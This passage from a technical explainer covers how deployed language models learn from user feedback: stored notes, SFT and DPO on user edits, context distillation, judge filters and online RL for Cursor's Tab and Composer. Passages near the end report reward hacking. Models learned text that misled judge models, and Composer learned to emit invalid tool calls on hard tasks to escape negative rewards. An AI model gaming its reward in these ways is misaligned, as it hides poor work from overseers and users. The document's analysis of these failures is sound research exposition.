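Agents in the second and third conditions then wrote a short rule of the form "when this happens, do that". An agent that knew only that it had failed could record what to avoid, but not what to do instead. The rules went into Spark, a memory service made by the authors' company, where the agents could search for them in later conversations.

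| Model | Feedback | Success per attempt | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | None | 6.4% | 13 |
| Mistral Large | Verdict only | 10.3% | 16 |
| Mistral Large | Verdict and correction | 17.0% | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 24.8% | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Verdict and correction | 39.7% | 62 |

With corrections, Mistral Large solved 9 tasks in the first round and 23 in the fourth. Corrections had the largest advantage over the verdict alone on the 84 tasks that the model never solved without memory. It solved 22 of them with corrections and 5 with the verdict alone, since an agent that knows only that it failed still has to find the right action by trial. But in the next round it repeated 88% of the solutions it had found with the verdict alone, compared with 65% of those it had found with corrections.

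Each model's notes also helped the other model. Mistral Large scored 28.9% with Claude Sonnet 5's notes, compared with 17.0% while building its own. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 24.8% to 31.4% with Mistral Large's notes.

One objection is that the agents were storing answers to tasks they would meet again. Tablan and colleagues reply that the simulated customer words things differently each time and that the notes work for another model, although that model faced the same 97 tasks. The first-round results are more informative. By the time the agent reached the later tasks, it had already stored lessons from most of the earlier ones, yet its first-round success was about the same as without memory. The lessons helped when a problem recurred but did little for new ones. Tablan and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark, whose tasks mostly depend on separate rules.

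The feedback was also always correct, which users' complaints are not always, and each condition ran only once. The result is still useful for a bank whose customers bring the same problems every week, but it is weak evidence about whether an agent gets better at banking.

### Can stored text replace weight updates?

The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that notes are enough for most practical purposes. After each task, the model would write a few short memories that stay in its context, the text it can see at once, and longer documentation to look up when needed. In the essay's example, a model with room for a million tokens reserves half for the current task and adds 10,000 tokens of memories a day, so the other half fills up in 50 days. By then, a new model has arrived that can compress the notes.

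The author thinks memory works poorly today because the model has to guess what a fresh copy of itself won't know. The author suggests using RL to reward a model when its notes help later copies on similar tasks and don't distract them on unrelated ones, but presents this as an untested sketch.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, holds that a model can learn a truly new set of interlocking concepts only if its weights change. He imagines a model trained on data with all linear algebra removed, then given textbooks on the subject in its context. He predicts that it couldn't solve hard problems that go beyond the books. A model passes its input through a fixed number of layers for each token it produces. To follow a page on eigenvectors, it would first have to work out what matrices are, then how to multiply them, and so on, all within those layers and with no lasting change to build on.

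However, a model can write down intermediate conclusions and read them back, which gives it far more steps. Byrnes replies that these notes are just another textbook the model doesn't understand. His experiment is still a thought experiment because running it would require training a large model from scratch on filtered data.

The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because the essay concedes that notes don't make a model more intelligent and leaves that to the next generation of models. The remaining dispute is over how much of a deployed model's work requires new concepts rather than new information.

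*Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to tell whether a scaffold lets a model solve new tasks or makes it more reliable on tasks it can already solve, by letting a system attempt each task many times. On LawBench, where the task is to name the charges in a legal case, an optimised scaffold raised a 20-billion-weight model's success on a single attempt by 25 points. This put it 16 points above a 120-billion-weight model with a plain scaffold. Given 64 attempts, the larger model solved 60% of the tasks at least once and the smaller one 56%. About 21 of the 25 points came from tasks the small model could already solve some of the time, so the scaffold mostly made it more reliable.

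A scaffold can help a model solve more questions when the model lacks information. On one HotpotQA question, about the producer of the film *Blow Out*, the original scaffold repeated the question as its second search and missed the relevant document in all 128 attempts. An optimised scaffold searched for the right name and answered correctly 122 times. But across the hard questions, two optimised scaffolds solved 71% and 73% at least once in 128 attempts, compared with 71% for the original. A model four times the size solved 78% with the original scaffold.

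*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) directly compares two text-based methods, GEPA and ACE, with weight updates, mostly on Qwen3 8B. The weight-update methods include GRPO, which trains the model on its own fresh attempts, and self-distillation, which trains the model on new material while keeping its output probabilities close to those of its previous version. The benchmark also covers two compression methods, one of which packs documents into a small trained add-on.

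When the model had to learn tool use, finance and biology in turn, GEPA gained almost 40 points on finance, then lost nearly all of them during the biology stage. Only self-distillation finished at or above its starting level in all three. Compression made little difference.

The second test used facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. GEPA learned the most new facts but made the model worse on facts that hadn't changed, and self-distillation made it worse still. GRPO, the RL method, learned new facts with less harm. An appendix repeats the test without the edits that changed only formatting, and most of the harm disappears. In that version, self-distillation neither learned the changed facts nor did worse on the others, while GRPO still improved. The evidence that RL helps is therefore stronger than the evidence that the other methods damage what a model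 already knows.

In a third test, the model predicted from annual reports whether a company's shares would rise. It got worse at predicting future years with GEPA, ACE and GRPO, while with self-distillation it scored about 62%. With 50 test reports per year, chance can move a yearly score by seven points, so this ranking is weak evidence.

Both approaches helped agents carry out chains of actions in a simulated Gmail. On three-step chains, an ACE playbook raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter model on a stronger agent's successes raised its score from zero to 40%.

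These results are evidence against relying on one evolving prompt for everything, but they don't refute the essay. Its proposal would keep finance and biology notes in separate documents, and it assumes a far more capable model than Qwen3 8B. The results also don't test Byrnes's claim, because finance questions and updated facts don't require a system of concepts missing from the original training.

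Current agents are far from learning a job through experience. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) sets 120 professional tasks, each with five levels that build on work from earlier levels. The best system passed 47.7% of the levels and finished all five in 23.3% of the tasks.

A company can use Kim and colleagues' method to decide how to repair a particular failure. If the model succeeds once it has the missing fact or tool, the company can fix the failure without changing the weights. If the model still fails after many attempts with everything it needs, better wording is unlikely to help, and the company needs a stronger model or more training. Even when a prompt already fixes the failure, the company may want to train its effect into the model so that the model doesn't have to read the prompt each time.

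## Turning corrections into training data

Engineers have to turn what the user did into a form a training program can use before they can train a fix into the weights. Suppose someone asks a coding assistant for a function that averages the day's orders. The assistant's function divides the total by the number of orders, so it crashes on a day with none. The user adds a line that returns zero for an empty list and writes, "This crashes when there are no orders."

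If the company has permission to train on the exchange, it can do so in four ways. It can train the model to reproduce the edited function. It can train the model to prefer the edited version to the original. It can have the model try again, test each attempt on an empty list and keep one that works. Or it can show the model the user's comment and measure how that changes the probability of each piece of the original answer.

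### Copying the edit or comparing it with the original

Copying the edited version is SFT. The training program adjusts the weights to reduce a number called the loss:

SFT loss = −(1/n) Σ log P(y′ᵢ | xᵢ)

Here n is the number of corrections, i counts through them, and Σ adds up the results. xᵢ is the request with any earlier conversation, and y′ᵢ is the answer after the user's edit. P(y′ᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the model produces y′ᵢ given xᵢ. With natural logarithms, an edited answer with a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so training pushes up the probability of every token in the edited function, including those in lines the user never checked.

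Preference training also uses the original answer, yᵢ. The usual method for such pairs is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It relies on a measure of how much more likely training has made an answer:

r(y) = log( P(y | x) / P₀(y | x) )

P₀ is the probability under a reference model, normally a frozen copy from before this training. The loss is then:

DPO loss = −(1/n) Σ log σ( β × ( r(y′ᵢ) − r(yᵢ) ) )

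The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Higher values of the setting β keep the model closer to the reference. Before training, both r values are zero, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the edited function and halves that of the original, then with β = 1 the loss falls to 0.22. The loss depends only on the difference between the two r values, so it can also fall when the edited function becomes less likely, provided the original's probability falls by a larger factor.

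Which method works better depends partly on how thoroughly people edit. If a user fixes one fault and leaves three, the edit is still better than the original, so comparing the two remains sound, but SFT trains the model to reproduce the three remaining faults. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, using summaries and emails written by Llama 3.1 8B. Another language model played the user and edited each text to suit a hidden list of preferences. A thorough editor applied the whole list, and a partial editor applied only some of it each time. The table shows how much editing the trained models' answers still needed from a thorough editor, as a fraction of the answer's length.

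| Training | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses added | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

SFT on thorough edits nearly halved the amount of editing summaries needed, but SFT on partial edits had almost no effect. DPO did better than SFT with partial edits, but with thorough edits it made the summaries worse than no training. Models trained with DPO, alone or combined with SFT, also tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the researchers removed the repetition before scoring. Training on the sum of the two losses worked very well for summaries but failed for emails with partial edits. A company would have to try several versions on its own traffic, which is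 roughly what Misra and colleagues recommend. They keep all the trained models and use the amount of editing to choose which one answers. The amount of editing can also serve as a penalty in RL, which the next section covers.

### Keeping the attempts that work

Many users complain without supplying a better answer. Engineers can give the model the complaint, have it try again several times, and run a check on each attempt. A check for the averaging function would call it once with an empty list and once with a few orders. An attempt that passes becomes an SFT example, but engineers first remove the complaint from the request so that the model learns to get it right the first time.

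A rewrite usually changes more than the complaint requires. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a factual correction that also alters an answer's organisation, detail and style. SFT then teaches the model all of those changes, although the user objected to only one sentence. The approach also needs a reliable check, which is easy to write for an averaging function but very hard for a letter of condolence.

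### Training a prompt into the weights

Context distillation trains a model without a corrected answer. Distillation means training one model, the student, to match the output probabilities of another, the teacher. In context distillation, the teacher is the model with a helpful prompt or lesson in its context, and the student is the same model without it. If training succeeds, the student behaves as though the prompt or lesson were in its context.

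Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, describe a version in which the student writes an answer without the lesson. The teacher, usually a frozen copy, then goes through that answer token by token and computes how likely it would have made each possible next token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's by reducing this loss, averaged over many requests:

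Reverse KL loss = (1/|y|) Σₜ Σᵥ S(v) × log( S(v) / T(v) )

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. |y| is the number of tokens in the student's answer, t is a position in that answer, and v stands for each token that could come next. S(v) and T(v) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to v at that position.

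Suppose only two tokens could open the body of the averaging function: "return", which goes straight to the division, and "if", which starts a check for an empty list. The student gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The teacher's prompt includes the lesson "handle empty lists first", so it gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The loss at this position is:

0.8 × log(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.9) = 1.66 − 0.30 = 1.36

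If training moves the student to 0.3 and 0.7, the loss falls to 0.15. It reaches zero when the student matches the teacher.

Older versions had the teacher write the answers and used the forward divergence, which swaps S and T in the formula. The forward form penalises the student for giving a low probability to anything the teacher might write, which may lead a small model to spread its probability over too many tokens. The reverse form penalises the student for writing text to which the teacher gives a low probability. Because the student writes the answers, the training data are on-policy (they come from the version of the model being trained), and the teacher corrects mistakes the student actually makes.

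Ye and colleagues tried this with prompts written by an automatic optimiser. Llama 3.2 3B answered 59.4% of a set of medical questions correctly on its own and 66.4% with the prompt. After training, it reached 71.0% without the prompt using the older method and 76.3% using the on-policy one. On recognising hateful posts, the same model went from 30.7% to 83%, and the two methods did equally well. One likely reason the trained student outperformed the prompted teacher is that the student was trained on many questions of the same kind, with guidance on every token, whereas the teacher only had a page of instructions.

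### Learning from the user's next message

The lesson in the teacher's prompt can be the user's next message. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) builds on the observation that models often fix an answer after reading a complaint about it. The method inserts the user's next message into the original request, labelled as a message from the future, and recomputes the probability of each token in the model's original answer, so no one has to write a new answer.

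The signal for each of those tokens is log(T/S), where T is the token's probability with the user's follow-up message in context and S is its probability without it. If the assistant wrote "return" and the figures above applied, the signal would be log(0.1/0.8) = −2.1, and training would make that token less likely in this situation. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether water is wet and asks for only YES or NO. The model writes "YES, water is wet", and the user repeats the instruction. The repeated instruction makes the words after "YES" much less likely, so training mainly affects those words. When the follow-up is unrelated, such as a multiplication problem after a request for an email, T and S are nearly equal and the model barely changes.

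The training data came from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The researchers used WildFeedback, a subset of conversations in which users seemed to be giving feedback. About 14,000 of these conversations had at least one follow-up message, and they yielded about 50,000 examples. The researchers also trained Qwen3 8B on a random WildChat sample of the same size.

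| Benchmark | Qwen3 4B, before | Qwen3 4B, after | Qwen3 8B, before | Qwen3 8B, after | Qwen3 8B, random chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 37.9 | 46.1 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (obeying exact instructions) | 81.9 | 83.2 | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2, maths and coding | 9.0 | 7.8 | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard-v2, creative writing | 8.0 | 7.9 | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
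| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 58.1 | 58.0 | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

Apart from the smaller model's jump on AlpacaEval, the gains are one to three points, and two models from the Olmo 3 family gained less than two points on every benchmark. Still, training on raw complaints, with no labels or reward, didn't damage the models much even when nobody had selected the conversations.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also tried SFT on the same conversations, and the 4B model's AlpacaEval score halved to 18.9. That run trained the model to copy the logged answers, many of which users had complained about. The result shows that the gains didn't come from imitating GPT-4, but not whether SFT on corrected answers would have done as well.

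Li and colleagues provide a fairer comparison. They built pairs of better and worse answers from one set of feedback logs, then trained models by SFT on the better answers, by DPO on the pairs, and by distillation from the next message. They used MemoryBench, where a language model simulates the user, and measured performance on new requests.

| Training | Qwen3 8B | Ministral 3 14B |
|---|---|---|
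| None | 49.2 | 49.8 |
| SFT | 48.6 | 49.3 |
| DPO | 47.8 | 48.4 |
| Next message | 49.6 | 48.7 |
| Next message, sorted first | 55.9 | 53.2 |

None of the three plain methods helped by more than half a point. The last row is the researchers' own system, which splits each message into parts before training. Suppose a user asks for a short explanation, then replies that the answer gets a fact wrong and is too long, asks for a comparison with a kitchen, and also requests a poem on another subject. The wrong fact and the length are faults in any answer to that request, so the model should learn to avoid them by default. The kitchen comparison is an optional extra that suits this user, and the poem request is of no use because it has no bearing on the answer. When the system sorted real users' messages for Qwen3 8B, 19% of the parts were faults, 43% were optional extras and 38% were of no use.

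The sorting matters because the teacher is given the user's next message, which the student can't have. If the user asks in that message for the pasta to be vegan, distillation pushes the model towards vegan recipes for people who never asked for them. Li and colleagues train default corrections into one LoRA add-on, and a second add-on checks whether an optional refinement applies to each finished answer. For assistants that serve one person, *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (2026) instead gives both teacher and student a running list of guesses about the user's preferences, so that the teacher's only extra information is the newest message.

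Simulated users make all such methods look better than they would with real users. Feedback met Li and colleagues' criteria of being relevant, specific and actionable in 97.0% of the simulated tasks, but in only 50.4% of those from real conversations. The same problem affects Kleine Buening and colleagues' personalisation results. After 50 interactions with a simulated user who liked short, casual summaries, the trained model beat the original in over 85% of comparisons, but the same Qwen3 8B model both wrote the user's replies and judged the summaries.

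### Hints and scores in OpenClaw-RL

An agent's action may be followed by an error message or a tool's output instead of a user's reply. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains on all of these signals while people use the agent. OpenClaw is a personal agent that runs on the user's computer. It sends requests to a model on a server, and the server collects the exchanges for training.

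A judge model reads each action and what followed, then rates the action several times as good, bad or neutral. The majority vote becomes the RL reward. If the judge finds a usable correction in the reply, it also condenses that correction into a short hint. For example, "You should have checked the file first" would produce a hint, while "thanks, looks good" would produce only a score. The model with the hint in its prompt then acts as the teacher, and training adds the distillation loss to the RL loss.

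Kleine Buening and colleagues pass the whole message to the teacher and rely on it to ignore what doesn't matter. Extracting a hint removes much of the noise but makes the result depend on the judge. A vague hint can also make the teacher's predictions differ so much from the student's that training becomes unstable. Wang and colleagues therefore generate several hints, choose the one that makes the teacher's most likely tokens overlap most with the student's, and cap the effect of any single token. With a 32-billion-weight model, picking hints at random increased the sessions needed to learn the users' preferences from about 12 to 16.

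Language models again played the users. A student wanted homework answers without bold text or numbered lists, so they wouldn't look machine-made. A teaching assistant wanted detailed grading notes, and a teacher wanted warm comments. The table shows how many sessions passed before the agent, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights, met the user's preference unprompted three times in a row.

| Method | One model shared by all three | A separate model for each |
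|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 (stored notes, no training) | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee (stored notes, no training) | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Combining the signals clearly beats using either alone. Hints are informative but rare, while scores arrive after every turn. However, training had an advantage over stored notes only when the three users shared a model. When each user had a separate model, training was no faster than writing the preference down, and a note is much easier to delete. The preferences were also simple enough to state in a sentence, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the method can teach an agent something that a prompt can't.

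### A complete loop on two small games

Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, put these pieces together into a cycle that repeats. The work comes from Microsoft Research and uses two text games. In Frozen Lake, the model crosses a grid of nine squares, two of which are holes. In Sokoban, it pushes a box onto a target in a six-by-six grid. The researchers removed the rules from the instructions, so the model had to work out, for example, which symbol marked a hole. One round goes like this:

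1. The model plays many games of up to five turns each. After every move, the game describes the result in words and shows the new map.
2. The same model reads these trajectories one at a time and adds a lesson or two to a growing list, such as a rule it has inferred or a strategy that worked. It goes through this process ten times with different random choices, which gives ten lists.
3. Software cuts a second batch of trajectories off at each turn to create starting positions. The model chooses a next move without any lessons, a frozen copy with one of the lists acts as the teacher, and training reduces the reverse KL loss.
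4. The trained model goes back to the games and collects new trajectories for the next round.

The loop needs no reward and no human labels, and the training server never has to run the games. Not having to run them is useful to a company, which can't rerun its customers' systems.

A 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model initially solved 7.5% of Sokoban puzzles. It solved 10.9% with raw trajectories in its prompt and 18.2% with extracted lessons instead. After training, the model that learned from raw trajectories fell back to 7.8%, while the one that learned from lessons reached 21.4%. A trajectory includes every wasted move and every detail of one map, little of which helps on the next.

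On Frozen Lake, the 1.7-billion-weight model went from 7.3% to 23.8% with its own lessons in the prompt, and to 31.1% after training. Lessons from the larger 4-billion-weight model raised it only to 22.7%, perhaps because they described strategies that the small model couldn't carry out. Models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights all improved in both the first and second rounds, and the larger ones generally finished higher. Within a round, adding lessons to the prompt eventually stopped helping as the list filled the context. Training moved the lessons into the weights, so the next round could start with an empty list and an improved model. By the third round, the smallest model needed only about 70% as much text per turn.

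No person found the failures or chose the examples, so this loop is more complete than NVIDIA's. But it had no release gate, and Dong and colleagues fixed the number of training steps in advance and sent the last checkpoint of each round back to the games without testing whether it was the best one. The games also reported every mistake immediately and accurately, which users don't do. The success rate was 31% on a grid of nine squares, which is far too low to be useful.

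Choosing among the lessons would have helped. In earlier experiments, Ye and colleagues tested 300 lists of lessons on practice games and trained on the best one. The resulting model scored 38.3% on Frozen Lake, compared with 26.5% when they trained on untested lists. This selection is easy in a game because it's clear who won. For most user requests, a company has to rely on another model's assessment.

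### Model judges as filters

A model judge scores an answer to a request against a set of criteria, or picks the better of two answers. Typical criteria are accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. To build a training set, engineers keep the examples that score above a threshold. *DKL* (2026) describes a strict version of this filter, used to clean a test set of questions and answers about two books. Llama 3.1 70B rated each pair from 1 to 10, and the researchers discarded every pair rated below 10. This removed between a quarter and a third of the pairs, including about 71% of those that people had judged badly formed.

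Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 corrections are wrong, and the judge removes 71% of the wrong ones and 10% of the good ones. That leaves 580 wrong examples among 7,780, so the error rate falls from 20% to 7.5%. The judge couldn't recognise those 580 errors, so running it again would remove few of them.

AI judges agree with people often enough to be useful, but far from perfectly. In an early, much-cited result, GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on 400 pairs of answers, and the best setup reached 71.0% agreement (kappa 0.55). The study counts it as a disagreement when a judge picks a winner where people saw a tie, which lowers the figure. In the best setup, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap model, scored each criterion, explained its reasoning and judged every pair twice with the order of the answers swapped.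 If the two verdicts differed, the pair counted as a tie.

Some of the disagreement is systematic. Soumik gave the judges pairs with the same content, one in plain prose and one with headings and bullet points. Four of the five strongly preferred the formatted version. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose it 73% to 97% of the time, while two human readers chose it 57% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B and both Gemini models favoured padded answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured shorter ones. The order of the answers hardly mattered, though it was a serious problem in earlier studies. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites earlier research that found judges favour text they wrote themselves and text that resembles it. It also cites two small judges whose scores were highly repeatable but agreed poorly with a human panel's.

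A filter passes these preferences on to the next model. If a judge prefers bullet points, the training set will contain more of them, and the next model will use them more, whether or not users wanted them. Human labels can be an unreliable standard too. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that if annotators had no real opinion about some of the answers, a judge's agreement with their labels on those answers means nothing.

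A judge's skill also limits what a model can learn from its own filtered attempts. According to *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), the answers the judge picks must be right more often than the model's average attempt. If a model is right 40% of the time and the judge's picks are right 60% of the time, training on those picks can raise the model's accuracy. If the picks are also right 40% of the time, the judge has added no information about which answers are correct. The model's score might still rise because, as *Mind the Gap* (2024) notes, training can teach it the output format that a benchmark requires.

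A judge can agree closely with a stronger judge on a fixed set of answers and still be unreliable for training. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small judges to imitate a stronger one, then used them to provide rewards for RL. A judge with 14 billion weights reached 0.88 agreement with the stronger one, where 1 is perfect. As models trained on its scores, those scores kept rising while the stronger judge's scores fell. This is a case of reward hacking, or earning a high reward in a way that defeats its purpose. Larger judges delayed it but didn't prevent it. Models trained with judges that reasoned before scoring also did well with the stronger judge, but when the researchers read the outputs, they found that the models had learned to write text that misled both judges.

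## Reinforcement learning on live use

A company with enough traffic can use what users do as the reward instead of relying on a judge model. If a programmer keeps an edit, training makes similar edits more likely, and if the programmer deletes it, less likely. Cursor has trained two of its own models this way: Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit, and Composer, an agent that carries out whole requests.

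### The basic update

RL treats the model as a policy, π, which gives every possible action a probability. For Tab, the situation s is the code around the user's cursor, and the action a is either a particular suggestion or no suggestion. The reward R(s, a) depends on how the user responds. Training tries to raise the average reward:

J(θ) = average over situations of Σₐ π(a | s) × R(s, a)

Here θ stands for the model's weights. To improve them, the training program needs the gradient, ∇J, which is the direction in weight space that raises J fastest. A result called the policy gradient theorem gives it in a usable form:

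∇J(θ) = average of R(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s)

This follows from the fact that ∇π equals π × ∇ log π, which turns the sum over all possible actions into an average over the actions the model actually took. The program can estimate that average from n logged cases and take a step of size α:

θ_new = θ + α × (1/n) Σᵢ Rᵢ × ∇ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

The term ∇ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the direction of weight change that makes action aᵢ more likely. A positive reward moves the weights in that direction, a negative reward moves them in the opposite direction, and a reward of zero leaves them unchanged. Nobody has to model why users accept or reject an action. However, the model's behavior has to vary, because training can't reinforce an action the model never takes.

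### Teaching Tab when to suggest nothing

Tab runs whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor, and handles over 400 million requests a day. If the model is confident enough, the editor shows its prediction, which the user can accept by pressing the Tab key. Wrong suggestions are distracting, and sometimes the code contains too little information for even a perfect model to predict what the user will do next.

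Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe their solution in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025). In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, showing the suggestion earns on average:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an average reward of −0.15. A model that maximises this reward therefore shows a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. Rewards of 0.6 for acceptance and −0.4 for rejection would move the threshold to 40%. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

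GitHub Copilot used to handle the same problem with a separate filter. According to an analysis that Jackson and colleagues cite, a small model scored each moment using 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, Copilot showed no suggestion. Cursor trained the Tab model itself to decide when to show a suggestion, so that it could use what it had learned about code.

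The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes on the same traffic, users accepted about as many suggestions as before, since 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01. Tab improved mainly by interrupting people with fewer unwanted suggestions.

The acceptance rate is also easy to raise without making suggestions more useful. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that focusing heavily on it could favour many short, simple suggestions, so the Copilot team also began optimising for the number of characters that users accepted and kept. Cursor's adjustment for size deals with part of this problem, but its Tab results don't include how much of the accepted code survived.

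### Why logs go stale

The policy gradient formula averages over actions that the current version took. Once an update changes the weights, the existing logs come from an earlier version. Suppose the old version showed a type of suggestion half the time and the new one shows it a quarter of the time. The suggestion would appear in about 500 of a thousand old records, but in only about 250 of a thousand records from the new version.

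The importance ratio corrects for the difference by giving each record a weight:

wᵢ = π_new(aᵢ | sᵢ) / π_old(aᵢ | sᵢ)

The program then replaces Rᵢ with wᵢ × Rᵢ in the update. In the example, each record with a suggestion gets a weight of 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, and each record without one gets 0.75/0.5 = 1.5. The 500 records with a suggestion then count as 250, and the 500 without one count as 750, as they should.

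The correction becomes unreliable when the two versions differ a lot. If the old version showed a suggestion 1% of the time and the new one shows it 20% of the time, a thousand records contain only about ten examples, each with a weight of 20. Two or three hasty users could determine which way the model's parameters move. Long outputs make this worse, because the ratio for a whole answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the new version makes each of 1,000 tokens just 1% more likely, the ratio for the answer is about 21,000. Developers often cap the ratio, which stabilises training but makes the estimate slightly biased.

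Cursor's main remedy is to collect fresh data quickly. In 2025, Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a Tab checkpoint and gather the data for the next update. At 400 million requests a day, that is about 25 to 33 million requests per cycle. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), who argue in *Position* that deployed RL systems should keep learning, point out that the need for fresh data comes from the policy gradient method. Old logs might remain useful for longer under another method, although users' habits and software libraries would still change.

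Even measuring the ratio is difficult for a large model. Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, and Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which runs models for Cursor, explain why in Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. The servers that generate text and the program that trains on it can compute different probabilities for the same token from the same weights, because rounding errors depend on the order in which numbers are added. Composer 2 also sends each token through a few of its several hundred specialised parts, or experts. A tiny rounding difference can select a different expert, and training would then adjust a part of the model that wasn't used to produce the output. To prevent this, the servers record which experts they used, and the training program uses the same ones.

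### Why the batches are large

Whether a user keeps an edit is a noisy measure of its quality, so chance can hide a small improvement. Suppose users keep one style of edit 51% of the time and another 50%. With 1,000 examples of each, chance alone typically shifts the measured difference by about 2.2 points, more than twice the real gap. Cursor would need about 20,000 examples of each style for the gap to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for telling a real difference from chance. Halving the gap would quadruple that number.

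Few products have enough traffic for reinforcement learning on live use. NVIDIA's internal assistant collected about 100 ratings a week, so collecting 40,000 would take almost eight years. Tab and Composer also have the advantage that their users provide a signal just by working, without pressing a rating button.

Simulated training needs fewer examples than live training because the program can give the model the same task many times (16 or 128 in Dzhulgakov's examples). Subtracting the average score from each attempt's score then cancels out the task's difficulty. If 4 of 16 attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each pass counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. A live request produces only one attempt, so a user's rejection doesn't show whether the answer was poor or the request was unusually hard. Only a large number of other requests can average this out.

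### Composer's five-hour cycle

In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described how Cursor had extended live training from Tab to Composer (*Improving Composer through real-time RL*). One cycle goes like this:

1. Software in the editor records what users do after each of Composer's responses and translates it into signals.
2. Cursor's servers collect billions of tokens from interactions with the current checkpoint and turn the signals into rewards.
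3. The training program calculates how to change all the model's weights and applies the changes.
4. The new checkpoint goes through a set of tests for regressions. They include CursorBench, which consists of tasks from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint to people who use "Auto", the setting that lets Cursor choose the model.

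The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several checkpoints a day and train almost entirely on data from the current version. Jackson and colleagues don't say whether a person approves each release. People designed the reward and had to repair it when training went wrong.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, in which different users receive different versions during the same period.

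| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

All three changes are in the right direction, but Cursor gives no starting rates, sample size or margin of error. It also doesn't say whether the first two figures are relative changes or percentage points. If 80% of edits stayed in place before, a relative change would bring the figure to 81.8%.

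None of these figures measures whether the code was correct. An edit with a hidden security flaw stays in the codebase until someone finds it, and a user who gives up sends no follow-up. The share of edits that users keep can also rise because the model attempts only the safer ones. To rule this out, readers would need to know how often Composer made edits, and one of the faults Cursor found in its training reduced that rate. The test compared versions of a model in use, so it doesn't show whether spending the same computing time on simulated tasks would have achieved more.

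### Broken tool calls

Composer reads files and runs programs by issuing tool calls, which are commands in a fixed format. Cursor at first discarded training examples that contained an invalid call. Composer then learned to issue invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because it never received a negative reward for a discarded example.

For example, if an attempt with working tool calls succeeds only 20% of the time on a hard type of task, and success earns +1 and failure −1, a working attempt earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average. Discarding an attempt with broken calls has the same effect on the update as giving it a reward of 0, which is higher than −0.6. Training therefore makes working attempts less likely and, because the probabilities must add up to 1, broken calls more likely.

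If these are the model's only two options and p is the probability of a broken call, the average policy gradient update is:

change in log( p / (1 − p) ) = k × p(1 − p) × (reward for a broken call − average reward for a working attempt)

The constant k sets the step size, and the table uses a large value, 10, so that the effect appears within a few updates. In the first row, Cursor discards broken calls, so the difference in rewards is 0 − (−0.6) = +0.6. The second row starts where the first ends, but broken calls now count as failures with a reward of −1, so the difference is −1 − (−0.6) = −0.4.

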